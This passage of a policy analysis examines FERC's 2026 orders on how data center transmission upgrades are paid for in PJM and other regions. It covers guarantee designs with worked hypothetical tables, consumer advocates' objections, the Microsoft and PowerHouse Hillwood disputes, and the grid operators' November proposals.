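| Yearly upgrade cost | Demand that arrives | No guarantee | Average rate guaranteed on 1,000 MW | Full upgrade cost guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120M | 1,000 MW | +17.8 | +17.8 | 0 |
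| $120M | 500 MW | +65.9 | +17.8 | 0 |
| $120M | None | +120.0 | +17.8 | 0 |
| $60M | 1,000 MW | −35.6 | −35.6 | −35.6 |
| $60M | 500 MW | +9.4 | −35.6 | 0 |
| $60M | None | +60.0 | −35.6 | 0 |

A guarantee of the upgrade's full cost protects other customers better when the upgrade is expensive, while a guarantee based on demand protects them better when it is cheap. If the data center with the $60 million upgrade never opened, a demand-based guarantee would make its supplier pay almost $96 million a year, and other customers would profit. Microsoft objected to ComEd's formula for much the same reason.

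These figures assume that the supplier guarantees payment for every megawatt requested. If the guarantee covered only 64 percent of the scheduled charge, as in Aligned's contract with ComEd, and the data center with the expensive upgrade never opened, other customers would pay roughly $50 million a year more.

The cost to other customers also depends on when the data center's guarantee covers its full demand. If the guarantee follows the data center's own growth schedule, other customers pay almost $98 million more in a first year at 200 MW, compared with $18 million more if it covers the full 1,000 MW from the start. FERC acknowledged the problem, saying that other reasonable methods might account for the delay between building upgrades and reaching full demand. Rosner likewise wrote that the agreements could address the problem "depending on how they are structured".

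FERC also wants fewer shortfalls. Rosner explained that a data center company has an incentive to propose the same project to several utilities and see which can connect it soonest and most cheaply. Utilities may then plan for demand that will appear in only one place or not at all. The orders propose a nonrefundable application fee, disclosure of duplicate requests, and financial commitments or milestones that become stricter as a study proceeds. These requirements would make speculative requests more expensive, but a company could still meet all of them and later cancel a data center for business reasons.

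### How large the guarantee must be

FERC's order contains support for both of the guarantees in the table, but its support for the one based on demand is more specific. FERC preliminarily found that the minimum contribution "should be based on the level of jurisdictional transmission service (in MW) requested". It tied the payment to a shortfall in demand. As examples of cost recovery agreements, it cited ComEd's and PECO's contracts, which guarantee revenue rather than the cost of particular upgrades.

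A few paragraphs earlier, however, FERC described a contribution "commensurate with the costs incurred to provide the requested transmission service", including upgrade costs, and wrote that the supplier should be "ultimately responsible" for those costs. A $102 million guarantee does not fit that description well when the upgrades alone cost $120 million a year.

FERC may have thought that the two standards would usually give the same result. It noted that the megawatts requested determine what PJM or the transmission owner studies, and that the study determines which upgrades are necessary. Bigger requests tend to need bigger upgrades, but the two are only loosely related, as Chang had argued in the PECO case.

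The shortfall condition is also a problem for a cost-based guarantee. The zero in the table's first row assumes that the minimum payment applies even when the data center reaches full size. If it applied only after a shortfall, the supplier would pay the ordinary $102 million for a successful data center and $120 million for a failed one. Other customers would then be $18 million a year worse off if the project succeeded, but no worse off if it failed. FERC probably did not intend that result, which is another reason to think it meant a demand-based guarantee.

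Law firms summarized the orders differently. Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026) describes an agreement that would make large customers bear the "risks and costs" of the upgrades they need. Van Ness Feldman describes a minimum contribution with the more modest aim of reducing the cost burden.

The commissioners' statements do not settle the matter. Swett promised "a future of fair cost allocation" without giving a formula. Rosner wrote that the agreements would make large loads pay "their fair share of the costs incurred to serve them", whether or not they arrived as planned, and that he would welcome other ways to protect consumers. Either kind of guarantee would cover his example, a data center that never shows up.

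LaCerte's language was closer to a cost-based standard. He expected PJM to ensure that large loads "cover the costs they incur to integrate with the grid" and to align its proposals with state efforts to carry out the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. He also asked state commissions to check that their retail tariffs protect other customers. But in the ComEd cases he and Swett had rejected a strict reading of the "higher of" policy, so his statement probably does not commit him to a cost-based guarantee.

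Chang was the most explicit, repeating her warning that contributions "untethered from any assessment of the actual cost" of serving a data center might not protect other customers. She did not want the case "limited to a pre-defined solution set" and cited filings by FirstEnergy, the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative and WIRES as worth considering. Her vote for the order therefore does not mean that she accepted a guarantee based only on demand.

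FERC asked the parties to propose structures for the agreement and a minimum level of cost recovery. In July, state consumer advocates asked FERC to clarify that it would accept only an agreement covering the full upgrade cost, according to Utility Dive's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

The orders would make a cost-based guarantee easier to calculate. FERC proposed that each study take no more than 60 to 90 days and end with an estimate of the upgrade costs. Chang had complained that the ComEd contracts lacked such a figure. The estimate would not be binding, so the agreement would also have to specify who pays if construction costs more than estimated.

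### What the orders leave in place

FERC's inquiry into who pays for transmission upgrades is narrower than news coverage could suggest. Tamborrino and Kirkland (2026), in *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*, described "a sweeping investigation" into how grids and utilities divide the cost of supplying data centers. But FERC wrote that its finding on cost recovery agreements did not call existing regional cost allocation methods into question, so PJM's formula for regional lines would stay.

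That sentence mentions only regional methods, and FERC did not propose a new way of charging for local projects. It described the cost of upgrades for large loads as part of the transmission owner's revenue requirement, and its remedy is a minimum payment toward that total. See wrote that the approach "supports continuing the Commission's policy to roll most network upgrade costs" into the common rate.

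See did not rule out change. She said the tools that might help states protect retail customers included "direct assignment in appropriate cases" and other ways of allocating costs. She also thought experience with PJM's new services for data centers beside power plants might show whether FERC needed to do more about cost shifts.

States also still decide how to divide retail costs, as FERC confirmed in its June 18 announcement. A household could therefore still pay for a data center's upgrade even if its supplier met every obligation to FERC.

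FERC also told PJM and the transmission owners to allow a reasonable period before any new rules took effect and to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements. Parties close to completing an agreement when the new tariff provisions are filed with FERC would get time to finish it. ComEd's contracts should therefore stay in effect, with their lower guarantees.

A company that has bought land and ordered equipment on the basis of a contract has a fair claim to keep its terms, and reopening contracts could delay projects. But because FERC set the cutoff at the filing of new tariff provisions rather than June 18, utilities and data center companies had several months to negotiate under the old rules. Any company that expected the new agreement to be more expensive had a reason to sign before the cutoff.

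### Cheaper ways to add capacity

See supported the shared rate but wrote that it works for customers only if FERC keeps upgrade costs under control. She wanted grid operators to look harder at what she called alternative transmission technologies, also known as grid-enhancing technologies. These get more capacity from existing lines, often within one to three years. Dynamic line ratings let a line carry more power when the weather is cool or windy. Power flow control devices steer power from overloaded lines to lines with spare capacity. Advanced conductors are replacement wires that can carry more power.

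FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff should require planners to evaluate these technologies in every study of service for a large load, even if the supplier does not ask. Planners who chose a conventional upgrade would have to show in the study report that the alternatives were not feasible, or would not be cheaper or faster. FERC stressed that it was not requiring anyone to use the alternatives. It noted that under rolled-in pricing, other customers may bear part of the cost of an upgrade, so they have an interest in the least expensive option.

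Even modest savings can matter. In the hypothetical zone, cutting the cost of the $120 million upgrade by one-sixth would bring it to the break-even point of $100 million and eliminate other customers' $18 million increase.

It is less certain how often such savings are available. Chang cited a project in San Jose, California, where Pacific Gas and Electric said that power flow control devices had reduced overloads by up to 34 percent and made room for another 100 MW at a congested substation. That much capacity is useful for a small site, or for a large one in its early years, but the hypothetical data center needs ten times as much. A 1,000 MW campus far from strong transmission lines will probably still need new lines.

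Data centers can also reduce the need for upgrades by using less power when the grid is under strain. FERC had ordered interim and contract demand services for data centers beside power plants, and it proposed to offer the same services to flexible data centers. A company that reserved 600 MW of firm service instead of 1,000 MW might need fewer upgrades. Under a demand-based guarantee, its supplier would also owe a smaller minimum payment.

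The technology requirement depends on people who may have little financial reason to press for the cheapest upgrade. Transmission owners make less profit from a low-cost device than from a new line. The study report would go to the data center's supplier, which accounts for 1,000 of the 9,000 MW in the hypothetical zone. Under rolled-in pricing, it therefore pays only one-ninth of any upgrade cost. If cheaper equipment saved $20 million a year, the supplier would keep about $2 million, though it might still want the equipment to connect sooner. It would have a stronger reason if it had to guarantee the full upgrade cost even at full demand, because cutting the yearly cost from $120 million to $100 million would then reduce its payment by the full $20 million.

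## Objections to the orders and the replies, June to October 2026

Consumer advocates from PJM states told FERC in July that it had identified a cost shift in its June order but left in place the rules that cause it. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel challenged the order on July 17, 2026, joined by the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the Delaware Division of the Public Advocate and the Illinois attorney general's office. Utility Dive reported that advocates from five states objected in all. They want FERC to change how PJM divides upgrade costs. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the merits of their request by the end of October.

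In two disputes that reached FERC by August, data center companies accepted that they should pay for the grid they use but objected to the contracts that utilities had written to make them pay.

### Why the advocates think transparency is not enough

FERC expects state commissions to use its proposed database to charge data centers for their upgrades. The advocates answered that a state can divide only the costs PJM's rules have already assigned to each supplier, and cannot move a cost from one supplier to another, even within its borders. "State regulators cannot change PJM's federally approved rules," said David Lapp, who heads the Maryland Office of People's Counsel.

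Suppose a utility in the hypothetical zone serves the new 1,000 MW data center and 6,000 MW of older demand, while a rural cooperative serves the other 2,000 MW. Rolling in upgrades that add $120 million a year to the zone's costs raises the cooperative's transmission charges by about $4.4 million a year. With the database, the state commission could see what the upgrades were expected to cost and make the data center compensate the utility's other customers. The cooperative would still owe its $4.4 million, because it owes that money under a federal rate. Situations like this are common in Maryland, Ohio, Delaware and Illinois, which let customers choose among competing suppliers.

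The advocates' legal argument starts from FERC's acknowledgment that it has a "duty to address the risk of cost shifting". They argued that under PJM's rules the shift is certain, so the Federal Power Act requires FERC to "remedy the actual cost shifts". They also said FERC had ignored "substantial legal and practical obstacles" to state action and assumed that state regulators hold powers they do not clearly have.

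The advocates asked FERC for new cost allocation rules and asked it to clarify which costs the cost recovery agreements would cover. They also wanted transmission owners to credit the payments promptly to the customers who had been paying for the upgrades.

They have not agreed on a replacement for rolled-in pricing. In its separate May complaint about regional lines, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked FERC to make data centers pay 100 percent of upgrade costs in advance, "with appropriate crediting", and pay for using the system. In June, Delaware's advocate had endorsed FirstEnergy's plan, which gives no credits.

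The advocates' main evidence is the example in which other customers pay 42 percent of an upgrade's first-year cost. It assumes a 200 MW data center that needs $232 million of transmission investment, or $1.16 million per MW. Concentric Energy Advisors used the same size and unit cost in its study for the transmission industry but reached the opposite conclusion. The two results are compatible because they cover different periods. The advocates looked at the first year, when the equipment is new and its yearly cost is highest. Concentric looked at 30 years, long enough for the data center's payments at the standard rate to exceed the cost of the upgrades. Other customers are in effect lending the data center money, and they are repaid only if it stays.

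The example does not support the advocates' claim that PJM's rules "inevitably" shift costs, because a shift is certain only where upgrades are expensive relative to the existing rate. The data center in the example contributes $21 million of the $36 million needed in the first year, apparently through its ordinary transmission charges. If its upgrades cost $250,000 per MW, as FirstEnergy has estimated for its own territory, the first-year cost would be about $8 million. The same charges would more than cover it, leaving other customers better off.

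Analysts at the bank Jefferies accept the advocates' basic premise. In August, they noted that residential and other customers were sharing transmission costs driven by data centers, according to Utility Dive. They named data center demand as a key reason Exelon, FirstEnergy and PPL, another Pennsylvania utility company, were increasing transmission investment.

### FERC's reasons for leaving cost allocation alone

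Many commenters warned before June that households might subsidize grid upgrades for data centers. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) replied that it shared the concern but was "limited to addressing jurisdictional transmission rates". It left retail rates to the states and wanted to give them information they could use "as they see fit". It was also encouraged by new state tariffs, voluntary contracts such as ComEd's, and the White House pledge.

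This explains why FERC did not address retail rates, but the advocates objected to wholesale rates. In the preceding paragraph of the order, FERC claimed "exclusive authority" to ensure that transmission rates are just and reasonable when large loads join the grid. If that is right, only FERC, not a state, can correct the cooperative's $4.4 million charge.

FERC and the advocates disagree mainly about what counts as a cost shift. FERC attributed the risk to the way transmission owners evaluate upgrades and their costs, and to speculative requests for data centers that may never open. On that view, the problem is projects that fall short. The advocates also count the upgrade costs that other customers ordinarily share under rolled-in pricing, even when a data center opens on time and uses all the power its developer promised.

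FERC can reasonably deal with one problem at a time, and it already has a separate case about regional lines in Maryland's complaint. But that complaint does not cover local upgrades like the one in the advocates' example. In June, FERC did not change how those upgrades are priced, and it did not explain why the cost to other customers is fair when the upgrade is expensive.

PJM came closer than FERC to replying to the objections. In July it told FERC that it would consider, in its coming proposal, the concerns raised in requests for rehearing and clarification. The Federal Power Act lets parties treat a rehearing request as denied if FERC does not act on it within 30 days, so FERC's silence could allow them to go to an appeals court. The court would probably find a challenge premature because the June findings are preliminary and have not changed any rates.

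### A three-month extension

FERC gave PJM and its transmission owners until August 17 to respond to the June order. Several observers doubted this was enough time. Devin Hartman of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted "relatively cursory reports, not detailed reform proposals". Gretchen Kershaw of Grid Strategies called the schedule "really aggressive" and expected grid operators to ask for a pause.

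PJM and a large group of its transmission owners asked FERC for more time on July 28. PJM wanted to consult its members, who would hold an advisory vote on October 28. Constellation supported the delay, as did a coalition of industrial customers and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members include large technology companies. FERC (2026) granted it on August 14, moving the deadline to November 16 and the date for replies to December 16. The other grid operators also received extensions to mid-November.

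In their request, the transmission owners, among them American Electric Power, Dominion, Exelon and FirstEnergy, told FERC that they have "exclusive and unilateral rights" over regional rates and rate design in PJM, including cost allocation, and that they would write the standard cost recovery agreement themselves. They did not respond to the advocates' calculations, but if their claim is correct, PJM cannot make the change the advocates want on its own. The owners would have to propose it, or FERC would have to find the present rules unjust and impose new ones.

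The owners' willingness to file a standard contract is still a change from the spring, when most defended the shared rate and individually negotiated guarantees. They have reasons to welcome a standard. Zujian Li of the credit rating company Morningstar DBRS told Utility Dive that the orders gave utilities a clear framework for deciding who pays for new infrastructure and how long a customer stays financially responsible for it. A transmission owner that earns a return on an upgrade also benefits from a reliable guarantee of payment, whichever customers bear the cost.

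FERC attached a condition that favors companies making their own proposals. Any respondent that filed tariff changes by November 16 would not have to answer the show cause order or its list of questions while FERC considered the changes. The company could also ask FERC to close the case upon accepting the changes, as long as the company explained which of FERC's concerns they resolved. The advocates may therefore have to argue for new cost allocation rules in response to a proposal that does not mention such rules.

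The delay also gave utilities and data center companies three more months to negotiate contracts under the old rules.

### Microsoft and the Wisconsin contracts

In Wisconsin, Microsoft objected to contracts that it would help pay for but had not negotiated. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage grid in the eastern and central parts of the state, had filed four amended project agreements and a minimum transmission charge agreement for large loads. ATC negotiated them with its affiliate Wisconsin Electric Power Company, the utility that is to serve Microsoft's data center campus.

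Utility Dive reported Microsoft's objections in August. The company said it was "fully committed" to paying the infrastructure costs of its data centers, as it had promised in the White House pledge, but found "errors, contradictions and inconsistencies" in the agreements. It objected mainly to four terms.

**Minimum charge.** Microsoft said the agreement had no mechanism to stop Wisconsin Electric's other retail customers from paying for the new facilities. The minimum charge binds the utility but doesn't determine how the utility recovers the money.

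Microsoft said large customers such as data centers could pay for the same equipment twice, first through a minimum charge and again through their regular rate.

Microsoft called the proposed early termination fee an unjustified windfall for ATC. Such a fee protects other customers only if the transmission owner credits it against the shared rate.

**Payment during construction.** ATC wanted to recover some costs through "construction work in progress", a method that lets a utility earn a return on a project before it enters service. Microsoft said ATC had not justified this. If the hypothetical zone's $900 million upgrades were half finished and the owner earned 10 percent before taxes, someone would pay $45 million a year for equipment that no one could use yet.

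ATC and Wisconsin Electric replied that the agreements would protect other customers from the costs of the Microsoft campus. ATC called them "directly responsive" to FERC's June orders. Wisconsin's Public Service Commission considered the agreements better than past practice but "far from fully responsive" to FERC's order to MISO, the region's grid operator, and wanted more work on them.

Microsoft would benefit from lower fees, so the state commission's criticism is better evidence than Microsoft's objections that the agreements need changes. But the commission did not endorse Microsoft's specific complaints. Microsoft asked FERC to appoint a settlement judge, a neutral official who helps the parties negotiate.

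The case is an early test of FERC's own design because the contract, like FERC's proposed cost recovery agreement, includes the data center's supplier as a party but need not include the data center. A transmission owner and a utility can therefore set terms that a third company will pay for, and when the two are affiliates, neither has much reason to bargain hard. FERC presumed that ComEd's contracts were fairly bargained, but that presumption would be difficult to extend to a contract between affiliates.

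### PowerHouse Hillwood and ComEd

The Illinois dispute is about the security a developer must provide. PowerHouse Hillwood, a joint venture of PowerHouse Data Centers and Hillwood Corporation, had signed a transmission security agreement with ComEd for a planned data center. ComEd then asked FERC to cancel the agreement. PowerHouse Hillwood says that the disagreement is over when a security deposit was due, and that ComEd also canceled a retail service agreement awaiting approval by the Illinois Commerce Commission. The developer has sued.

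PowerHouse Hillwood accused ComEd of using monopoly power to stop the project. It told FERC that Exelon's utilities write different agreements for different customers, and warned that utilities could use their monopoly power "as a bludgeon" until FERC approves standard terms. The developer noted that FERC has rules to prevent anticompetitive treatment of power plants connecting to the grid, but no similar rules for large loads.

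In its request for cancellation, ComEd treats the security as essential to the deal, and a utility has good reasons to be strict about it. If a data center is never built, the deposit may be the only money available to cover its upgrades, so a utility that lets a developer pay late puts all its other customers at risk. Scott Engstrom of GridX, which makes billing software for utilities, had raised the problem in March, when he told Utility Dive that a utility must be confident that a customer promising perhaps $100 million a year will still exist when the payments fall due. That sum is roughly what the hypothetical data center's supplier would guarantee.

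A utility that can cancel a project over a deposit deadline also has great power over a company that cannot connect elsewhere. PowerHouse Hillwood's account does not establish that ComEd abused that power, and a court may have to decide who missed which deadline. But the account gives developers a reason to support a federal standard contract, even one with demanding financial security requirements, because the terms would be public and the same for everyone.

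Commissioner Chang and the consumer advocates distrust privately negotiated contracts because they may charge data centers too little, while Microsoft and PowerHouse Hillwood think the utility has too much control over the terms. A standard contract could resolve both groups' procedural objections, but they would still disagree about how much data centers should pay.

### A shield against early lawsuits

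Lawyers and analysts mostly praised FERC for avoiding a fight over its authority. Jennifer Danis of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity told Bloomberg Law that each grid operator would have to answer with facts from its own region. She expected the resulting record to reduce "future litigation entry points". Former FERC chairman Mark Christie preferred the orders to what he called the Energy Department's "very flawed regulation". Larry Gasteiger, who runs the transmission trade group WIRES, said FERC had respected state authority and avoided a long rulemaking.

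The protection from appeal is temporary, because once FERC accepts or imposes new tariff terms, its decision will be final enough for a state, a utility or a consumer advocate to appeal. Matthew Christiansen, an energy lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, thought legal questions were more likely to arise over the grid operators' solutions than over the orders themselves.

Until then, the same protection also works against customers who want a court to rule on rolled-in pricing. Waiting does little harm to a state worried about federal overreach, but it hurts households more because transmission owners keep adding the cost of data center upgrades to the shared rate.

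Proceeding region by region could also produce inconsistent rules on how grid operators define, study and connect large loads, National Law Review warned. Mona Dajani of the law firm Cooley expected "six regional answers to the same question", including different answers on cost allocation. A company choosing between sites in PJM and MISO would have to compare their rules as well as their power prices, and might favor the region with the smaller required guarantee.

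### Two decisions in October

On October 9, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for connecting large loads. PJM had wanted to cut back power to large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC held that this would intrude on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The decision concerned power supply, not the price of upgrades, but it indicates that FERC sees limits on how far a federal tariff can control service to particular retail customers, even when a grid operator asks for that control. A guarantee paid by the supplier for its transmission service is therefore legally safer than a federal charge imposed directly on the data center. The concern about discrimination is also relevant to cost rules, because a special charge for large loads would have to be justified by the costs they cause.

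In June, Commissioner David LaCerte called his warning that FERC might impose its own rules "a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). After the October ruling, that warning is more convincing for transmission charges than for decisions about which customers get power.

In the other October decision, FERC approved Duke Energy Carolinas' new transmission rules for large loads despite concerns about cost shifts (Howland 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). Duke is outside the regions covered by the June orders. Former commissioner Allison Clements had criticized FERC for leaving out such areas, noting that about a third of Americans live in them. Commissioner David Rosner said Duke's rules offered "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections". He went further than in June, calling consumer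 protections "inadequate across the country" and saying that FERC might need to take more action.

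## What the grid operators proposed in November 2026

PJM's proposal would show state regulators what data center upgrades cost, but it leaves states and transmission owners to decide who pays. PJM filed it on November 16, 2026, the extended deadline. Five of the six grid operators had submitted tariff proposals by November 19, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). According to Howland, the operators other than PJM focused on flexible loads, rules for large loads that bring their own power supply, and cost transparency.

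Flexibility can reduce the need for new lines, and transparency can help a state commission write a retail rate, but neither determines who pays for an upgrade. The filings may also contain cost recovery agreements, whose formulas would matter more to other customers. An agreement can protect those customers if a data center never opens but still leave them paying if one opens on schedule and needs expensive upgrades. In the hypothetical zone, a data center that opens as planned and needs the $120 million upgrade costs other customers $18 million a year.

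### Who may propose what in PJM

PJM cannot rewrite its own cost-sharing rules. In *Atlantic City Electric v. FERC* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FERC could not make utilities give up their right under section 205 to propose their own rates, so PJM's transmission owners kept control of rates and rate design. PJM proposes most of the other terms of transmission service.

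Only the owners may propose changes to the formula for dividing the cost of regional lines or to the procedures for local planning, according to a notice from their administrative committee, the TOA-AC (2024). Any change needs the committee's approval, after consultation with PJM's members, so a single owner that wants data centers to pay more for regional lines cannot change the formula alone.

The table shows this division, what PJM announced in November, and what the owners told FERC in July they expected to file.

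| Part of the rules | Who proposes changes | Announced or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of requests for transmission service | PJM | One study for power plants and large loads |
| Standard cost recovery agreement | Transmission owners | A standard contract |
| Rates for the new flexible services | Transmission owners | New rates, and penalties for exceeding service limits |
| Local planning procedures | Transmission owners | Possible changes to make costs more visible |
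| Formula for regional lines | Transmission owners | Not among the expected changes |

### PJM's one-year study

PJM's plan, Fast Energization, would study new power plants and large loads together in a single process that takes one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). PJM would require proof of readiness and financial commitments earlier to remove speculative projects, and would offer new services to customers willing to limit their use of the grid.

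In a draft from August, PJM (2026) divided the year into three stages. In the first three months, PJM would run three to five quick rounds of analysis so that a developer could see early results before committing to the project. An eight-month study of the effects on the grid would follow, then a month to complete the agreements. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for a large-load study, so a reliable cost estimate could arrive much later than FERC intended. The early rounds could provide a rough estimate, but a supplier would take a risk by signing a guarantee based on it.

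With stricter entry requirements, utilities should build fewer upgrades for data centers that never open. The requirements do not help other customers when a data center opens and its upgrades are expensive. PJM did not include the amounts of the financial commitments in its announcement. Money that a developer posts to stay in the study also differs from collateral that covers transmission charges for ten years.

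PJM narrowed its treatment of costs as it developed the plan. In a July presentation titled *Show Cause for Large Loads Conceptual Approach*, PJM's director of interconnection planning (Bielak, 2026) read FERC's order as requiring that customers serving large loads "are allocated costs for new transmission" needed for firm service. The method would have to be consistent with the transmission owners' existing ways of recovering costs. Under rolled-in pricing, a supplier that pays the ordinary transmission rate already bears a share, so this reading need not change anyone's bill. Three weeks later, PJM listed "Transmission Owner cost recovery" among the items its changes would not affect.

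PJM also planned to keep the definition of an eligible customer unchanged, so the data center's supplier would still sign the owners' agreement in most cases if that agreement follows FERC's outline.

In November, PJM Inside Lines described the purpose of the cost information as "empowering states to bill Large Loads for those costs". The Trump administration had asked for more. On October 8, in *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the Department of Energy urged PJM to require large new users to pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. PJM's plan leaves it to state commissions to impose that requirement, so it does not resolve the main objection the Maryland Office of People's Counsel raised in July.

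### Direct assignment in a joint study

Studying large loads alongside power plants could still change who pays, depending on how PJM treats the upgrades the study identifies. PJM already charges suppliers directly for the upgrades that new requests for firm service require, but the suppliers of most data centers avoid that charge by using local planning.

If PJM brought those suppliers into the joint study and applied the same charge, the hypothetical data center's supplier would pay for the whole $120 million upgrade. PJM did not announce plans to do this. In August it said it was not changing the owners' process for connecting large loads, which suggests the cost of upgrades from local planning would stay in the shared rate.

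The joint study also raises the question of how to divide the cost of upgrades that a power plant and a data center both need. PJM charges power plants for their upgrades, while the data center's part may go into the shared transmission rate. Suppose PJM attributed half of the hypothetical $900 million upgrade to a new power plant. The plant's owner would pay $450 million, and the amount going into the transmission rate would fall from $120 million a year to $60 million. Other customers would then save $36 million a year instead of paying $18 million more.

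The method of attributing costs could therefore matter as much to households as the terms of a guarantee. Power plant owners would have good reason to object if PJM charged them for capacity that mainly served data centers. They might also recover some of the expense through higher power prices, which would reduce households' savings.

### What the database would cover

FERC proposed a database of local upgrades only. PJM gave a broader reason for its own plan, saying that several separate processes now handle transmission for large loads and that states have trouble seeing all the resulting costs. A joint study could show more of those costs in one place.

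But PJM does not control the local planning procedures, where the costs of most data center connections first appear. According to FERC, the transmission owners were still considering in July whether to revise those procedures. Unless the owners provide detailed local data, a state commission could see the results of PJM's study without learning about a substation that the local utility built for the same data center.

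### The transmission owners' agreement

The transmission owners gave FERC a plan in July that listed a standard cost recovery agreement but did not specify a minimum payment, an amount of security or a number of years. Those terms will determine whether the agreement protects other customers from expensive upgrades or only from failed projects.

The owners, who include Exelon and FirstEnergy, started with very different models. Exelon's utility ComEd uses contracts that guarantee a minimum revenue, and FirstEnergy proposed a separate expansion rate in June.

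In the hypothetical zone, with the $120 million upgrade, an agreement like ComEd's would leave other customers paying more than before, whether or not the data center opened. Under FirstEnergy's plan, they would pay less than before if it opened. If it never opened, they would pay nothing extra as long as the collateral covered the whole unpaid cost.

ComEd's model is easier for a large group of utilities to adopt, because it uses the existing transmission rate and needs no upgrade estimate for each customer. It is also closer to FERC's description of a minimum payment based on megawatts requested. FirstEnergy's model protects other customers better, but FERC would have to decide whether it violates the ban on charging twice. A standard contract could avoid the choice by letting each owner fill in its own formula. Developers would then know the form of the contract in advance but not the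 price.

Silver Run Electric, a transmission owner outside that group, told FERC it expected to propose a standard service agreement through PJM's stakeholder process. Its list was more specific about the problem and included cost recovery, financial security and "rate treatment provisions intended to mitigate cost shifting". Unlike a payment for shortfalls, a rate treatment provision could cover a data center that opens as planned. Silver Run also said it would coordinate with PJM, so its ideas may appear in a joint proposal instead of a competing one.

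### How the other regions divide upgrade costs

Outside PJM, an upgrade can be a local or regional expense depending on its voltage and purpose, which is why FERC expected the answers to differ by region.

**MISO**, the Midcontinent grid operator, charges the cost of local projects and projects needed to meet basic reliability standards to the zone where they are built. It spreads the cost of Multi-Value Projects, which are large lines planned in groups for several regional benefits, over a much wider area. The Chicago appeals court upheld MISO's method in 2013, after rejecting PJM's plan for 500 kV lines in 2009.

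The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) uses a "highway/byway" method that FERC approved in 2010. All zones share the cost of planned lines of 300 kV and above. For lines between 100 and 300 kV, the local zone pays two-thirds and the region pays one-third. The local zone pays for smaller lines.

CAISO, the California grid operator, combines the cost of facilities of 200 kV and above into a single charge for everyone who uses its grid. Each utility's own customers pay for its lower-voltage facilities.

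**ISO New England.** Customers in all six states share the cost of most reliability upgrades of 115 kV and above, in proportion to their monthly peak demand. ISO New England can exclude costs it considers unreasonable for the region to share, such as the extra expense of burying a line at a town's request.

**NYISO.** Each New York transmission owner recovers most of the cost of its own system from customers in its territory, largely through retail rates set by the state. The cost of lines chosen to meet state policy goals can be spread more widely.

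The next table applies these methods to an upgrade costing $120 million a year. It assumes that the data center's zone accounts for one-fifth of its region's demand and energy use. For PJM's regional line, it also assumes that the zone accounts for 60 percent of the modeled use, as in the earlier example.

| Grid operator | Type of upgrade | Data center's zone pays ($M) | Rest of the region pays ($M) |
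|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Local project | 120 | 0 |
| PJM | 500 kV regional line | 48 | 72 |
| MISO | Local or basic reliability project | 120 | 0 |
| MISO | Multi-Value Project | 24 | 96 |
| SPP | Line between 100 and 300 kV | 88 | 32 |
| SPP | Line of 300 kV or above | 24 | 96 |
| CAISO | Below 200 kV | 120 | 0 |
| CAISO | 200 kV or above | 24 | 96 |
| ISO New England | Regional reliability upgrade | 24 | 96 |
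| NYISO | Local project | 120 | 0 |

When customers outside the local zone pay most of a line's cost, a guarantee could send money to the wrong customers. Suppose SPP builds a 345 kV line for a data center that never opens, and the supplier owes a minimum payment of $100 million a year. If the local owner credits all of it to customers in its own zone, they gain $76 million after paying their $24 million share of the cost, while customers elsewhere still lose $96 million. To protect customers elsewhere, the owner would have to credit the payment in the same proportions as the cost.

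New York and California have an advantage over the multistate regions because almost all the customers who share a cost are in the same state. The state's commission can try to recover that cost from the data center through retail rates without relying on another state to do the same. California's commission, however, cannot change how much each utility owes under the federal charge for high-voltage lines.

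### Charging by energy instead of peak demand

California's charge also favors existing customers because CAISO bills for each megawatt-hour of energy, whereas most transmission rates depend on peak demand. A data center that runs day and night therefore pays more than a customer with the same peak that runs for fewer hours. MISO also charges for Multi-Value Projects by the megawatt-hour.

Suppose existing customers in the hypothetical zone use an average of 55 percent of their peak demand over the year, and the data center uses 85 percent. Existing customers consume about 38.5 million megawatt-hours and the data center about 7.4 million. Adding the $120 million upgrade brings the revenue requirement to $920 million, or about $20 per megawatt-hour. The data center's supplier pays $149 million, and existing customers pay $771 million, which is $29 million less than before the data center arrived.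 When the rate was based on peak demand, the same upgrade raised their costs by $18 million.

The break-even cost of the upgrade rises from $100 million to about $155 million a year. An energy charge can therefore protect other customers from fairly expensive upgrades without direct assignment, as long as the data center opens and runs steadily. If the data center never opens, the charge does not protect them, because the supplier buys no energy for it.

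An energy charge also complicates FERC's plan for a minimum payment based on megawatts requested. To convert the data center's request into an expected payment, CAISO would have to assume how many hours a year it will run. If the hypothetical data center's guarantee assumed 55 percent use instead of 85 percent, it would cover only about two-thirds of the payment expected at 85 percent.

### What FERC's orders and the operators' earlier steps add

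Van Ness Feldman reports that FERC credited PJM and SPP with taking early steps to serve large loads. SPP's steps are a 90-day study process and temporary service for customers awaiting upgrades. They do not change the highway/byway method.

FERC proposed that large loads in California sign the cost recovery agreement themselves. This would bind the companies that decide whether to build, but the payment would still be too small to cover an expensive upgrade.

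MISO began its response in late August, when it proposed technical requirements for large loads, according to Utility Dive. The proposal includes limits on how quickly these loads can change their demand and rules for staying connected during disturbances. The requirements do not assign upgrade costs, though they may prevent expensive damage or blackouts. The clearest test of cost recovery in MISO remains the dispute over the contracts for Microsoft's Wisconsin campus.

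The emphasis on power supply in several regions also reflects what FERC requested. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), FERC required each operator to report within 30 days on whether it had enough generation for large loads. Requiring a data center to bring its own power plant may protect households from higher capacity costs, but the transmission upgrades will still be necessary unless the rule also reduces the data center's use of the grid.

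### The calendar for comments and decisions

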